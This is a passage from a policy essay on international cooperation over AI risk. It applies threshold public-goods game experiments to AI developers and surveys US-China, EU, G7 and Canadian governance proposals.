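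The incentives explain why. If a group needs 150 chips and is on course to contribute exactly 150, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back the chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player still saves €1 but loses an average of €0.15 from the added risk plus the €0.05 payment, or €0.20 in total, even though the chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players together.

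In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. They found a dividing line. Players often avoided the disaster when the range was small enough, and almost never did when it was larger. The same arithmetic shows roughly where that line should be:

| Threshold | What holding back a €1 chip costs the player | Does the player gain by holding back? |
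|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €15.05 | No |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | No |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | Yes |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | Yes |

If AI companies are in a similar position, as Mengesha argues, scientific panels might make no difference to cooperation for years. Experts are nowhere near knowing the danger point to within a few percent, and narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not change the incentive. Better science might greatly improve cooperation once estimates become precise enough.

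The comparison is loose, though. The students were strangers playing for a few euros, whereas the leading AI companies and governments deal with each other constantly and can retaliate. By most relevant measures, there are also fewer than ten of them. Other differences make cooperation on AI harder. In the game, a generous player could make up for a selfish one, but a careful developer cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a reckless one. Every student also agreed that the threshold existed, whereas some AI developers would deny that there is one for AI.

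Governments can partly avoid the problem by creating a known threshold. In the widest version of the game, a reliable fine of more than €0.80 for each chip held back would make contributing worthwhile again, even though nobody knew the real danger point. The ozone protocol's trade rule did something similar. An agreed limit on AI can support cooperation without matching the true danger point, but it must be precise, and the other parties must be able to see who has broken it.

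### Talks between Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The United States and China have reached at least one narrow understanding. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to verify compliance. The Trump administration has been hostile to anything broader. In September 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China takes nearly the opposite position in public, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The organisation would also increase China's influence, so the proposal doesn't prove that Beijing would accept inspections.

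The 2026 summits did not bring the United States and China closer, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At the G7, which does not include China, leaders made commitments on protecting children and on more compatible rules among advanced economies, and discussed sharing information about incidents. Researchers who do not speak for governments agree on more. Qiao and colleagues, whose report had Chinese and British leads and contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, call for joint safety evaluations, shared incident reports and ways to check whether developers keep their commitments. Western safety researchers ask for much the same things.

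According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections. EU officials hope that a weaker President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again.

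The midterm elections improve the chances of a treaty less than they seem to. Congress can pass laws that match European ones, but the president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A treaty would also have little effect on Chinese developers unless China joined.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which would be lighter than a treaty. The signatories of the open letter on enforcing the AI Act asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards that each country then applies itself. A board on that model would not need the US Senate's approval, so governments could set it up much sooner than a treaty. However, it could not force its members to comply.
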